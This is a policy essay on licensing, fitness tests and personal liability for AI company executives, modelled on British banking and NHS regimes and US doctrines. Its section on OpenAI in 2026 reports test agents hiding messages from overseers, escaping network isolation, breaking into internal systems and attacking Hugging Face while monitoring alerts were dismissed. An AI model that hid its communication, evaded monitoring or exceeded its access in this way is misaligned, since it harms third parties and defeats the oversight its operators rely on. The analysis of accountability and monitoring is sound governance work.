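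In 2013 the bank revealed a £1.5 billion hole in its capital. That November, MPs asked Flowers how large the bank's assets were. He said £3 billion, but the correct figure was about £47 billion. Soon afterwards a newspaper published a video that appeared to show him buying drugs, and he later pleaded guilty to possessing them.

The scandal was mostly about the drugs, which an interview and a criminal records check would probably have missed. His ignorance of banking was far easier to discover, and the regulator knew about it but approved him anyway because it expected other board members to compensate. The chair of a bank runs the meetings at which directors challenge the executives, and it is hard to see how he could have done that well without knowing roughly how big the bank was. A board's collective suitability can excuse a gap in one member's knowledge, but each member needs to know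 enough to do their own job.

Since then, banks have had to check candidates more thoroughly before applying for approval, and a chair also needs a statement of responsibilities. These changes make it harder for a bank to nominate somebody like Flowers without explaining why, but they don't guarantee that the regulator would reject the candidate. The PRA's record of refusals gives no evidence that it would.

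### Health service directors in England

The English health service tried a fitness test that did not require a regulator to approve directors, and the results were poor. After the scandal over patient deaths and neglect at Stafford Hospital, the government introduced a fit and proper person requirement for directors of NHS trusts in November 2014. Trusts had to satisfy themselves that each director had good character and the right skills, and had not been responsible for, "privy to" or otherwise involved in serious misconduct or mismanagement. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, checked whether trusts had followed a proper process but did not judge the directors itself.

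The barrister Tom Kark and his colleague Jane Russell reviewed the requirement on the government's behalf in 2019. They found that it neither ensured directors were fit for their posts nor stopped unfit ones from moving to another trust. Trusts mostly ran checks on paper and collected declarations from the directors themselves. When a director left under suspicion, a settlement agreement and a bare reference could keep the next employer from finding out why.

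Kark and Russell recommended common standards of competence, a central database of directors, full mandatory references and a body with the power to disbar people for serious misconduct. They also wanted to delete the words "privy to" from the test, since a director might know about wrongdoing without being to blame for it. An AI law should make the same distinction, because some of the best candidates to run a developer may be people who saw a safety failure at their last company and objected to it.

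The government accepted the standards and the database first. In September 2023, NHS England introduced a new framework that included a standard reference for board members but still left the judgement mainly to employers. In July 2025, more than six years after the review, ministers said they would legislate to bar senior managers who committed serious misconduct.

The NHS experience is a warning for Britain's plan to let firms vet some senior managers themselves and just notify the regulator. The warning is stronger for AI companies, because a board whose members owe their seats to the founder is unlikely to find the founder unfit. An NHS trust at least has a chair from outside the executive team and a health department above it.

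### A draft test for an AI chief executive

The criteria below follow the outline of the banking test but rely on mostly different evidence. They depend on the regulator being able to demand documents and interview former colleagues, because a founder's own account of these matters would be very weak evidence.

| Criterion | Evidence to collect | What would count against a candidate |
|---|---|---|
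| Candour with boards and regulators | Board papers, letters to regulators, interviews with former directors and safety staff | Letting a board or regulator rely on something the candidate knew to be false or seriously incomplete |
| Record on safety commitments | A dated list of promises the candidate had the power to keep, with what happened to each | Dropping a promise without telling the people who relied on it |
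| Conflicts of interest and time | Shares, loans secured on shares, stakes in suppliers and competitors, other jobs | Hiding an interest, refusing to manage it, or running another large company |
| Grasp of the technology | An interview about the company's own models, tests and safety framework | Being unable to explain what the tests could miss or how to shut a model down |

Candour is the most important of the four, because a regulator that cannot trust a chief executive's answers cannot rely on much else the company tells it. It is also hard to judge from public information. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The law firm WilmerHale then investigated for a new board committee and concluded that his conduct did not require his removal, but OpenAI published only a summary of the investigation. A regulator could not responsibly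 pass or fail Altman on these public statements alone. It would have to read the full investigation, interview the directors on both sides, and compare what Altman had told them with the documents.

The regulator should distinguish between changing a safety commitment and breaking it. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the team that Jan Leike co-led. A regulator would want to know who could have prevented the shortages he later complained of, and whether anybody told the board. An executive who publicly drops a commitment and explains why the original test no longer works may even be showing good judgement.

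Counting broken promises, however, gives executives a reason not to make any. The regulator should also look at how the candidate carried out mandatory duties, such as following the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires.

Nobody who leads a frontier developer will be free of conflicts of interest, and a rule against owning shares would exclude nearly every founder and most experienced managers. The regulator could instead approve a candidate on conditions, for example that they sell no shares in the months around a major release. Loans secured on company shares deserve particular attention, because a fall in the share price after a delayed release might force the borrower to repay at once. The banking criterion of financial soundness matters mainly for these loans, since a wealthy founder is otherwise unlikely to take a bribe to cover personal debts.

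The rule on time would be more controversial. In 2025 Elon Musk was running Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, a combination that the EU's limit on directorships would not allow at a large bank unless the companies belonged to one group. The test is whether a leader can read a safety report and answer it the same day. Someone with three full-time jobs may not be able to, even if he has built several successful companies this way, as Musk's supporters would say.

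The interview on technology should test whether candidates understand how the company manages the risks of its models, rather than their expertise in machine learning. Suppose the fictional developer Pellworth nominates its head of sales, who has never trained a model, as chief executive. She should pass if she can explain which tests the next model has to pass and where the evaluators disagree, and knows whom to call to suspend it at any hour. A brilliant researcher who has never read the company's incident reports should not pass until he has read them. Writing down acceptable answers in advance and using a new panel for a second interview, as the FCA does, would help to protect candidates from an examiner who favours a particular theory.

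### Opinions about AI risk, and politics

A candidate's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe should not count towards the assessment. Experts disagree widely about it, and if a regulator rewarded one answer, all candidates would soon give it. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible but runs every required test is a better appointment than someone who puts the chance at 20 per cent and skips the tests.

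Party membership, donations and criticism of the government should not count either. A regulator that considered them could choose the industry's leaders by their politics, and executives would learn to keep quiet about bad rules.

A regulator can also consider what a candidate intends to do. If a chief executive announces that the company will ignore any order to suspend a model, the regulator can treat that as evidence of unfitness before it issues such an order. The Gambling Commission already counts an applicant's willingness to comply with its rules and work cooperatively with it as part of integrity. Respondents asked it to define that phrase, and it declined. An AI regulator should define it, because "cooperative" could easily come to mean agreeable. A narrower definition would require leaders to answer questions truthfully and obey lawful orders, but leave them free to challenge those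 orders in court.

The hardest case is a candidate who would welcome AI systems taking over from human beings. People are entitled to hold this philosophical view, but it bears directly on whether they would try to prevent a loss of control, which is one of the things a safety framework is for. A regulator that judged the belief itself would punish candidates for being honest about it, so the fairest approach is probably to ask every candidate the same practical questions about when they would stop a model, and to compare their answers with what they have done.

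### Founders already in post

When the Senior Managers Regime started in 2016, Britain let most sitting bankers carry their approval over. If an executive already held approval for an equivalent role, the bank sent in a notification and a statement of responsibilities, which avoided thousands of new assessments. Those bankers had already passed some test. The founders of AI companies have not, so approving them automatically would exempt the people whose power prompted the law.

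Testing everyone afresh would be fairer, and with so few people it would not take long. But if a famous founder failed, staff might leave with him and the company's value might collapse. The regulator might lower the standard to avoid this. British regulators rarely face this problem, because their candidates usually haven't started the job yet.

Another option is to test sitting founders only after a specific event, such as a serious incident, the company's failure to run a required test, the board dismissing the founder and then reversing its decision, or the founder gaining majority control. This is easier to defend politically because the regulator is responding to something that has happened. But if a serious incident were the only trigger, the regulator might not examine a founder's judgement until after it had led to the worst possible harm.

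The best arrangement is probably to give sitting leaders provisional approval on the day the law takes effect and assess them fully within a year. The regulator could then impose conditions on anyone with a fixable weakness, such as a rule that a founder may overrule the head of safety only with the written agreement of an independent chair. After that, specified events would reopen the assessment. One such event should be a model reaching a new level of danger in the company's own safety framework, because that changes the leader's job.

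A founder like Pellworth's, who holds no executive post, would take the controller test. It should concentrate on candour and conflicts of interest, because he does not need to know how to run evaluations but does need to avoid interfering with the people who run them.

### Licensing the safety officers instead

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Mark Thomas (2026) proposes that Congress create a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. Each developer would designate safety officers, who would sit on a committee with direct access to the organisation's board. Those who sign off the required evaluations could need a licence from the organisation, but Thomas does not propose a fitness test for chief executives.

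Safety officers would hold the licence personally, independently of their employer. Thomas compares it to the professional standing of actuaries and lawyers, who can lose their right to practise if they sign something false. A safety officer under pressure to approve a launch could refuse on the grounds that a false sign-off could end their career. The licence would also make it easier to resign, since another developer would recognise it.

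The organisation could probably set up such a scheme sooner than a test for chief executives, because the scheme would judge technical skill and professional honesty, and founders would have less reason to fight it. But the exam does not yet have an established body of knowledge to draw on. Evaluators of frontier models still disagree about what their tests measure, whereas actuaries have centuries of mortality data to study. An early licence would have to rely less on technique than on the officer's conduct, such as reporting results in full and recording doubts.

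Licensing only safety officers would also leave the most powerful person untested. If the chief executive can release a model over the safety officer's objection, the officer's licence protects the quality of the evaluation but not the decision to release. FINRA, the body Thomas takes as his model, generally requires even the executives who actively manage a broker's securities business to register and pass an exam. Licensing safety officers would work best if the person who can overrule them also had to pass a test.

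### Whether a test can predict the use of power

The most basic objection to a fitness test is that it can only examine past conduct, such as a conviction, a false statement or a broken promise. It cannot show what a leader will do when they control systems more capable than any that have existed, because nobody has been in that position.

Research on ordinary hiring supports the objection. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) re-analysed decades of studies and found that structured interviews, with set questions and scoring, predicted job performance better than any other method they compared. The average correlation was 0.42, which means interview scores accounted for about 18 per cent (0.42 squared) of the differences in performance. Those studies covered common jobs in which employers can compare many workers, so predictions about the handful of people who run frontier developers would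 probably be worse.

Because serious misconduct is rare, even a fairly good test can fail more safe leaders than dangerous ones. If two out of 40 senior people would badly abuse their position, a test that catches 60 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly fails 10 per cent of the others would, on average, fail 1.2 dangerous people and 3.8 safe ones. About three out of four failures would be mistakes. This is a strong reason for the regulator to refuse people only on specific evidence of dishonesty or incompetence, and to deal with vaguer worries through conditions that a good leader could accept.

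*Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives critics who fear the technology most another reason to doubt the test. It argues that replacing a leader would not stop the race to build superintelligence. It suggests that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and its investor Microsoft might replace him with someone who would keep going, and that other developers would continue in any case. It also says that the heads of the top companies, as of 2025, did not seem rule-abiding or honest enough to make deals with, with the tentative exception of Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

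That opinion rests partly on private dealings, so a regulator could not use it as it stands, but the regulator could interview the people involved. The argument about replacement is partly right, because a fitness test does not slow a race among people who have all passed it. But the test would also apply to the replacement, so a board that wanted to replace a cautious chief executive could not simply appoint the most reckless person available.

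Banking regulators face a milder version of the same uncertainty, and the FCA says it wants people who are trustworthy now and likely to remain so. One practical answer is to make approval expire. If it lasted three years, a chief executive would have to reapply with a record of what they had done in the job, including the warnings they received, the releases they delayed and the objections they overruled. That record would be much better evidence than anything available on the day of the appointment, but it would come too late if the first serious abuse of power could not be corrected.

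## Proving that an executive failed to take reasonable steps

To punish a senior manager, a British regulator has to prove what that person did wrong as well as show that the company failed. An AI regulator that copied the British test would have to do the same. After a serious incident, it might know within weeks that the company had failed but take years to work out whether any one executive was at fault.

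### What the regulator must show

The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* sets the test for senior managers, usually called the duty of responsibility. The regulator must show that the firm broke a regulatory requirement and that the manager was responsible at the time for the activities where the breach occurred. It must also show that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach or stop it continuing.

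The Act also lets a regulator punish a manager who was knowingly concerned in the firm's breach, or who personally broke a conduct rule, such as the rule to act with due skill, care and diligence. A conduct-rule case can succeed even if the firm broke no rule. That would be useful in AI, because current law imposes few rules on developers.

The regulator normally has six years to begin a case once it has information from which it could reasonably infer the misconduct. The manager can take the final decision to a tribunal. John Pottage, who ran the British wealth management business of the Swiss bank UBS, did this under the older rules and won. He had ordered a comprehensive review of the business's controls in July 2007, some months after taking the job, and they turned out to have serious flaws. According to Law Gazette's *Financial services*, the FSA fined him £100,000 on the grounds that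 a better initial assessment and continuous monitoring would have shown him the flaws sooner. In 2012 the tribunal found, in a passage reproduced by Citibank, that Pottage had taken reasonable steps to deal with problems as they arose and that the FSA had not proved otherwise.

So a manager can run a business with serious flaws, fix each one as it appears, and still meet the standard. The decision protects executives who inherit problems, but it makes it hard to punish those who never ask whether several small problems have a common cause.

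### The reversed burden of proof

In the 2013 Act, Parliament reversed the burden of proof, so that executives would have to prove they had taken reasonable steps. *A change of heart* (Venkata, 2016) reports that the government, the PRA and the FCA all supported the reversal. But on 15 October 2015, less than five months before the regime was due to start, the Treasury announced that it was dropping it.

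HM Treasury presented the change, which introduced the present duty, in a paper on extending the regime to the whole financial industry. There was also pressure to drop the reversal of the burden of proof. CMS Law-Now's *Investigations and enforcement column* (2015) calls the reversal the regime's most controversial feature and reports that many people found it hard to reconcile with English legal principles. A head-hunter quoted in City A.M.'s *Treasury's U-turn plugs brain drain fears* said the reversal would "undoubtedly" have put people off joining boards. The amended test took effect on 10 May 2016, two months after the rest of the regime, according to the *Explanatory Note* (2016) to the regulations.

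Skadden's *The UK Softens Its Approach to Senior Banker Regulatory Liability* (2015) explains that, in practice, the regulator must now identify the steps that the manager should have taken and prove that he or she did not take them. Officials denied that this weakened the regime. The lawyer Simon Morris, quoted by CMS Law-Now, called it the most astonishing regulatory U-turn in decades but thought the reversal had never been likely to make a large difference.

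He may well have been right, because courts can read such a provision narrowly. Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill [HL] Debate* (2015) records a speech on the difference between a legal burden, where the defendant must persuade the court, and an evidential burden, where almost any evidence in the defendant's favour passes the burden back. The speaker added that courts dislike reversing the legal burden. If courts had treated the bankers' burden as merely evidential, an executive could have discharged it by producing a few emails.

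The burden of proof decides a case only when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. Suppose Moira Tennant, the fictional chief risk officer, says she asked her deputy over lunch about the trading desk's volatile profits. The deputy doesn't remember the conversation, and neither of them wrote anything down. Tennant would probably lose under the reversed burden, and the regulator would probably lose under the present law.

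Cases like this could be common at an AI developer whose founder prefers phone calls to written messages. A legislature could require executives to record particular steps, such as replies to safety warnings, and let the tribunal presume that an unrecorded step never happened unless the executive proved that it did. This could deal with such cases without making executives prove their innocence in general.

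Parliament has been more willing to reverse the burden for companies. Under a 2023 Act, a large organisation is guilty of an offence if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a similar offence for AI developers. If the prosecution proved that a company's AI system had caused harm above a set threshold, the company would be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. This burden is fairer on companies, which hold the evidence about their own safeguards, than on an executive who may have left years earlier and no longer have access to the files. But a company's conviction would not show which executive had been careless.

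### Jes Staley and the anonymous letter

Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. In June 2016 a board member received an anonymous letter, supposedly from a shareholder, about the bank's recruitment of a senior employee. It also raised Staley's part in handling concerns about that person at a previous employer. Staley thought the letter was malicious, and on 28 June he asked the bank's security team to find out who had written it.

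By then a second letter with similar complaints had arrived, apparently from Barclays employees. The next day a group of senior colleagues, including the head of compliance and the general counsel, advised Staley not to try to find out who had written the letters, and he agreed. On 8 July the compliance department told him by telephone that the allegations about recruitment appeared to be unsubstantiated. He wrongly took this to mean that the bank no longer regarded the first letter as whistleblowing. Three days later he told security that he had clearance to resume the search. Staff obtained the date, place and cost of the postage but could trace the letter no further.

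The FCA's *Final Notice* (2018) found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but did not accuse him of lying about the call. It measured him against a reasonable chief executive in the same circumstances, and it expected more of a chief executive than of other employees. He had a conflict of interest because the letter was partly about him. A careful chief executive would have kept away from the investigation, or at least asked compliance outright whether the letter still counted as whistleblowing and told them what he was about to do.

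Staley could also point to uncertainty in the rules, since Barclays' policy protected only employees and broader rules covering anyone who reported a concern did not take effect until that September. The FCA concluded instead that a chief executive should have been particularly sensitive to whistleblowing because the rules were changing. An AI regulator could use the same reasoning against an executive who treats unsettled science as permission to go ahead.

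To set Staley's fine, the FCA took 10 per cent of his annual income of about £4.59 million, or £458,900, and reduced it by 30 per cent because he settled early. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2018) imposed a nearly identical fine, and the Bank of England put the combined total at £642,430. It also said he made no personal gain. Staley kept his job, although the FCA later banned him over a separate matter.

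### Carlos Abarca and the supplier's letter

The regulators could use Staley's own instructions to prove what he did. An AI regulator would usually face a case more like the one against Carlos Abarca, which was about questions he did not ask.

Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. In April 2018 TSB moved its services to a new computer platform built by SABIS, an IT business belonging to TSB's Spanish owner, Sabadell. Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish arm before joining TSB. The customer data transferred successfully, but online, telephone and branch banking failed almost at once. The problems affected all 550 branches, and some lasted for months.

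About two weeks before the move, SABIS had written that it was confident the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the assurances from SABIS's own suppliers came with caveats. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) described the assurances as partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation". Abarca told his colleagues in a single paragraph that TSB could rely on the letter. He did not attach it, and nobody put it in the board's papers. Services that TSB had already moved had had problems for months, but he did not make sure that the bank formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

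The PRA used his statement of responsibilities to show that he was responsible for the relationship with SABIS, although he shared responsibility for outsourcing with another senior manager. It acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the move the previous year and had believed throughout that it would not happen until the bank was ready. But it concluded that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his post. It fined him £116,600, reduced to £81,620 because he settled. TSB itself had paid £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England.

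That wording leaves room for disagreement between competent managers. Abarca had accepted a promise as if it were a test result, so the PRA did not need to show that he had chosen the wrong platform or misunderstood the software. There is a close parallel in AI. According to Slabe, Anthropic said its models reached outside systems from test environments that were not sealed "due to a misunderstanding". An executive who had relied on a contractor's word in a case like that would have to say what evidence they had asked for.

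Both regulators brought these cases under conduct rules rather than the duty of responsibility, and both men settled, so no tribunal tested the regulators' reasoning. The PRA fined Abarca five years after the failed migration, and an AI company can release and replace several generations of models in that time.

### Recklessness, authority and signatures

Britain also has a criminal offence for bankers whose recklessness causes their bank to fail, in section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. Prosecutors must prove that a senior manager took or agreed to a decision, or failed to prevent one, while aware that it might cause the bank to fail. They must also prove that the manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position, and that the decision caused the failure. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison and an unlimited fine.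 Prosecutors do not appear to have used the offence since it took effect in March 2016.

One reason is that few British banks have failed since then, and another is that a failure usually has several causes that a defence lawyer can point to. An AI version would have to replace the bank's failure with a defined catastrophe, and nobody could use it until that catastrophe had happened. It might still frighten executives, but a regulator couldn't use it to respond to a near miss.

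American food and drug law requires much less proof. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a senior officer who had the authority to prevent a crime can be guilty of it without having known about it. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a small drug company that had shipped mislabelled and adulterated products. The jury had convicted him but could not agree about the company. *United States v. Park* (1975), which concerned rats in a Baltimore warehouse, confirmed the rule. Slabe notes that officers can avoid conviction by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

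A first offence carries up to a year in prison, and a repeat offence or one committed with intent to defraud carries up to three. Prosecutors use the doctrine sparingly. The best-known recent defendants are Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran the Iowa egg producer behind a large salmonella outbreak in 2010. They pleaded guilty without admitting to knowing the eggs were contaminated. A judge sentenced each to three months in prison, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

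The doctrine would appeal to an AI regulator because nobody would have to trace which executive read which warning. The head of a developer could be guilty simply because they had the power to prevent the breach. But as Slabe points out, the Supreme Court has largely kept strict criminal liability to offences with modest penalties, so the doctrine could not support long sentences. It would also punish some executives who had taken every sensible precaution.

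Signed certification applies before anything has gone wrong. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American chief executives and finance chiefs certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the controls behind the figures. Knowingly certifying a false report carries a maximum of ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, rising to 20 years and $5 million if the act was wilful.

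The first chief executive prosecuted under the Act was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Several of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and some testified against him, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. An executive's signature vouching for a statement does not prove that the executive knew it was false.

The Act has a gentler rule that avoids this problem. If misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the Securities and Exchange Commission can reclaim the chief executive's bonus and profits from share sales for the period. Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, returned $2.8 million in 2011, although the Commission had not accused him of taking part in the fraud. An AI law could treat bonuses tied to a model's release the same way.

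Certification would suit frontier AI as long as executives certified facts. A chief executive can truthfully certify that the company ran every test its safety framework required, on the dates listed, and that no written objection remains unanswered. A certificate that the model is safe would have the same weakness as the letter from SABIS.

### OpenAI, May to July 2026

Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they found an unapproved way to leave messages for one another and got onto the internet when they were supposed to be cut off from it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own network.

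The dates matter more than the technical details. An internal team saw some of this behaviour in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using the message board. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team made repairs, which happened to wipe the messages, and testing resumed. Within days the agents were communicating again, and the main attack on Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July.

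No British regulator had power over these tests. If one had, it would first have needed to prove a breach by the company. Breaking its own safety framework would count as a breach under California's SB 53, but it is unclear whether OpenAI broke its framework. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the incident. A personal conduct rule would avoid the need to prove a breach by the company.

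The next issue is responsibility. OpenAI has not published anything like a statement of responsibilities for its executives, so the jobs below are based on assumptions about how a developer might divide the work.

| Job | What that part of the company knew | What the manager could have found out | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | The models had fewer safeguards than public ones, and some tasks might be impossible | What agents had done in earlier runs, by using monitoring software the company already had | Who decided not to monitor these tests, and why |
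| Responding to security problems | Staff traced the June alert to the message board | That another team had seen similar behaviour in May | Who approved the restart in July, and what they had read |
| Following up odd behaviour | A team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in May | Whether the same thing was happening in other tests | Whom the team told, and whether any rule required it to tell them |
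| Running the company | Executives reportedly brushed aside internal safety warnings | Whether staff could stop a test without asking permission | Which warnings they received, and how they replied |

The decision on 27 June to let the test continue is probably the weakest basis for a case against a senior executive, because on-call staff made it and monitoring tools produce many false alarms. If nine out of ten similar alerts had been harmless, the decision might have been sensible. But if staff had never seen anything like it before, somebody senior should have heard about it that day.

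The restart in July looks worse. OpenAI says that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders of the July response, but on-call staff had traced an alert to it about a week earlier. A manager in charge of that response had dealt with the problem in front of them, so they could rely on Pottage's case. A regulator would reply with Abarca's case, because he too had seen earlier failures and had not formally reassessed the risk before going ahead. The outcome depends on what the manager asked before testing resumed. If they asked every team for related incidents and nobody mentioned what happened in May, they have a good defence.

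The lack of monitoring may be the strongest line of inquiry. OpenAI already used software to read the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It now believes the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That shows a practical step was available, but OpenAI improved the software after the incident using what it had learned, so a fair investigator would run the version that existed in June.

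On 26 August, OpenAI wrote in its technical report, as quoted by Axios, that early signals "could have triggered" a faster response, and in the accompanying post that they "should have triggered" one. "Should" comes much closer to admitting that the company fell short of a reasonable standard, because "could" means only that a better response was possible, but neither word identifies an executive who fell short.

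According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI asked the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research to cover only 7 to 13 July in their 91-page analysis. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI for information about May and June, when managers had the best chance to prevent the attack. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and other states have asked it to preserve documents, so some of the missing facts may still become public.

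### What to measure an executive against

An investigator needs a benchmark to judge whether an executive's steps were reasonable. The developer's own safety framework is the most convenient one, because the company wrote it and can hardly call it unreasonable. After the incident, for example, OpenAI adopted a rule that responders to its most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anyone with the logs can check whether responders followed it. But executives who face punishment for breaking exact promises will prefer vague ones, and the leaders of a company with a weak framework would only have to meet a low standard.

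No single company controls industry practice, but the whole industry may be careless. The directors of Royal Bank of Scotland benefited from this, because their thin checks on ABN AMRO were typical for such takeovers. Anthropic and Meta had incidents similar to OpenAI's, so an OpenAI executive could argue that nobody's containment was good enough. American judges have long been able to reject this kind of defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court held the tugboats' owner liable because a whole industry may lag behind in adopting a precaution that is cheap and available.

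A regulator can set the standard itself through guidance, though it may know less than the companies and its guidance will go out of date quickly. British financial regulators have found this hard even for firms that use AI rather than develop it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of a manager who approves an AI tool that tested well, after being advised that it might sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool handles 95 per cent of customers' cases properly and much faster than people did, but fails badly in the other 5 per cent. The law firm thinks there are strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but concedes that the point is arguable under the present rules.

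At a frontier developer, a rare failure could be much worse than a mishandled insurance claim, so a 95 per cent success rate would be a poor defence. It is probably best to treat the company's framework as binding, use guidance to set a minimum for all frameworks, and accept industry practice only as evidence. The minimum should focus on duties that don't depend on settled science. Evaluators who disagree about how dangerous a model is can still agree on whether a manager ran the promised test, answered a written warning, checked a supplier's assurance and found out why a system had failed before restarting it.

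### Judging the decision without its outcome

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 per cent thought it should. Another group read the same facts but also learned that the city had skipped the precaution and a flood had followed. In that group, 57 per cent found the city negligent.

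A formula from the American judge Learned Hand shows how the bias can change a verdict. He wrote in 1947 that a precaution is required when

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose pausing a test costs $3 million, and an accident would do $1 billion of damage. A manager who puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 1,000 sees an expected loss of $1 million and continues the test. A reviewer who knows the accident happened might put the chance at 1 in 20. The expected loss is then $50 million, and the manager looks reckless, even though the manager's evidence is the same in both calculations. For frontier AI, nobody has a reliable figure for the probability, so the reviewer has even more freedom to choose one after the accident.

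Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the decision rather than its outcome. Reviewers would check whether the people involved disclosed the evidence, stated how uncertain they were, answered the warning in writing and did not retaliate against the critic. A manager could then use the record of a careful decision as a defence if it ended badly, but would have no such defence after ignoring a warning without giving a written reason.

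Reviewers cannot set aside what they know about a famous accident, so the rule needs practical safeguards. A regulator could limit the file to documents that the manager had or could have obtained on the day. It could also mix the 27 June alert with twenty others from the same month, remove the names and dates, and ask experienced engineers from elsewhere which alerts would have led them to stop a test. If most would have let the test run after the 27 June alert, the regulator should probably drop that part of the case. Many engineers will have read about the incident, so this method would work better for events that the newspapers did not report.

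The rule applies equally to decisions that turned out well. An executive who releases a model without a required test, over a written objection, has failed to take reasonable steps even if the model never harms anyone. Regulators rarely hear about such cases because nobody has a reason to complain about a harmless release, so finding them would require checking the records of ordinary releases.

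## Removing and banning an executive

British and American regulators can remove a bank executive and ban them from the industry. In the best-known cases, though, the executive had already left the bank, and the ban came three to six years after the misconduct ended. An AI regulator would need to act much faster. It would also need power over shares, because a founder who controls the votes can run a company without holding a post in it.

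### Three British powers

Suppose the PRA loses confidence in Moira Tennant, the fictional chief risk officer whose trading desk lost £300 million. Its mildest option is to change the terms of her approval. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* allows this whenever the regulator considers it desirable to advance its objectives, so the PRA doesn't have to find her unfit first. A change may add conditions or a time limit, according to the PRA (2018). It can take effect immediately, although she and the bank may object. For example, the PRA might let Tennant stay provided that a second executive agrees to any increase in the desk's limits.

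If the regulator withdraws her approval instead, she loses this job but can still apply for a similar one at another bank.

A prohibition order can still apply to an executive after she moves to another firm. The FCA's *Prohibition orders and withdrawal of approval* (2025) explains that an order can cover every regulated role or only certain ones, and can apply to one firm, one type of firm or all firms. Before banning a senior manager, the FCA considers whether placing conditions on her approval would be enough. Its examples of past grounds for a ban or a withdrawal of approval include giving the regulator false information, other dishonesty and a serious lack of competence.

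An order has no automatic end date. The FCA sometimes indicates that it would be inclined to lift a ban after a certain number of years, but it doesn't have to, and the person would still need approval for any new senior post. Someone banned for incompetence can point to later training or supervision. An AI law should allow this too, since a leader who misunderstood a new technology can learn about it.

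### Notices, a panel and a tribunal

Under the statute reproduced in Better Regulation's *Prohibition orders*, a regulator that wants to ban Tennant must first send her a warning notice setting out the terms of the ban. If it decides to go ahead after hearing her reply, it sends a decision notice, and she can then take the case to the Upper Tribunal.

If she contests the case, a committee decides it, not the staff who investigated her. The FCA uses its Regulatory Decisions Committee, and the PRA uses the Enforcement Decision Making Committee, which hears each case in a panel of at least three members. The Bank of England's *Enforcement Decision Making Committee Report 2025/26* (2026) puts the committee's costs for the year at just under £95,000, about half of that for recruiting new members. This excludes the legal adviser and secretariat, whom the Bank provides. A regulator of frontier AI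 could easily afford a similar panel, even with those added costs.

The tribunal reconsiders the case from scratch and can hear new evidence. It can set a fine itself, but it can only uphold a ban or send it back to the regulator. The ban does not take effect while the tribunal is considering the case. In 2023 the tribunal ruled that the FCA had not shown that three people it wanted to ban lacked integrity, and strongly criticised the FCA's investigation, according to A&O Shearman's *At what cost?*. Solicitors Journal's *Fenech v Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) reports that in a 2026 case about pension advice, the tribunal upheld the bans but cut the fines sharply.

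The Upper Tribunal wrote in *Carrimjee v FCA* that, in its experience, the FCA comparatively rarely imposes a full ban for a one-off failure of skill and care. If an AI regulator followed the same practice, a chief executive who made one careless release decision would probably pay a fine and keep working, unless they had also lied about it.

### The American removal order

US banking agencies remove people under section 8(e) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. The FDIC's *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions* (2022), a manual from the agency that insures bank deposits, sets out three tests. An agency must meet all three, but each can be met in several ways. The last column lists possible adaptations of the tests for an AI law.

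| Test | What a banking agency must prove | A possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | The person broke a law, an order or a written agreement with the agency, took part in an unsafe or unsound practice, or breached a fiduciary duty | The person broke the AI law or skipped a required safety test |
| Effect | The bank suffered or will probably suffer a loss or other damage, depositors' interests were or could be prejudiced, or the person gained from the misconduct | The public faced a serious risk, even if nobody was hurt |
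| Culpability | The person was dishonest, or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety or soundness | The person was dishonest, or knowingly or repeatedly disregarded a danger |

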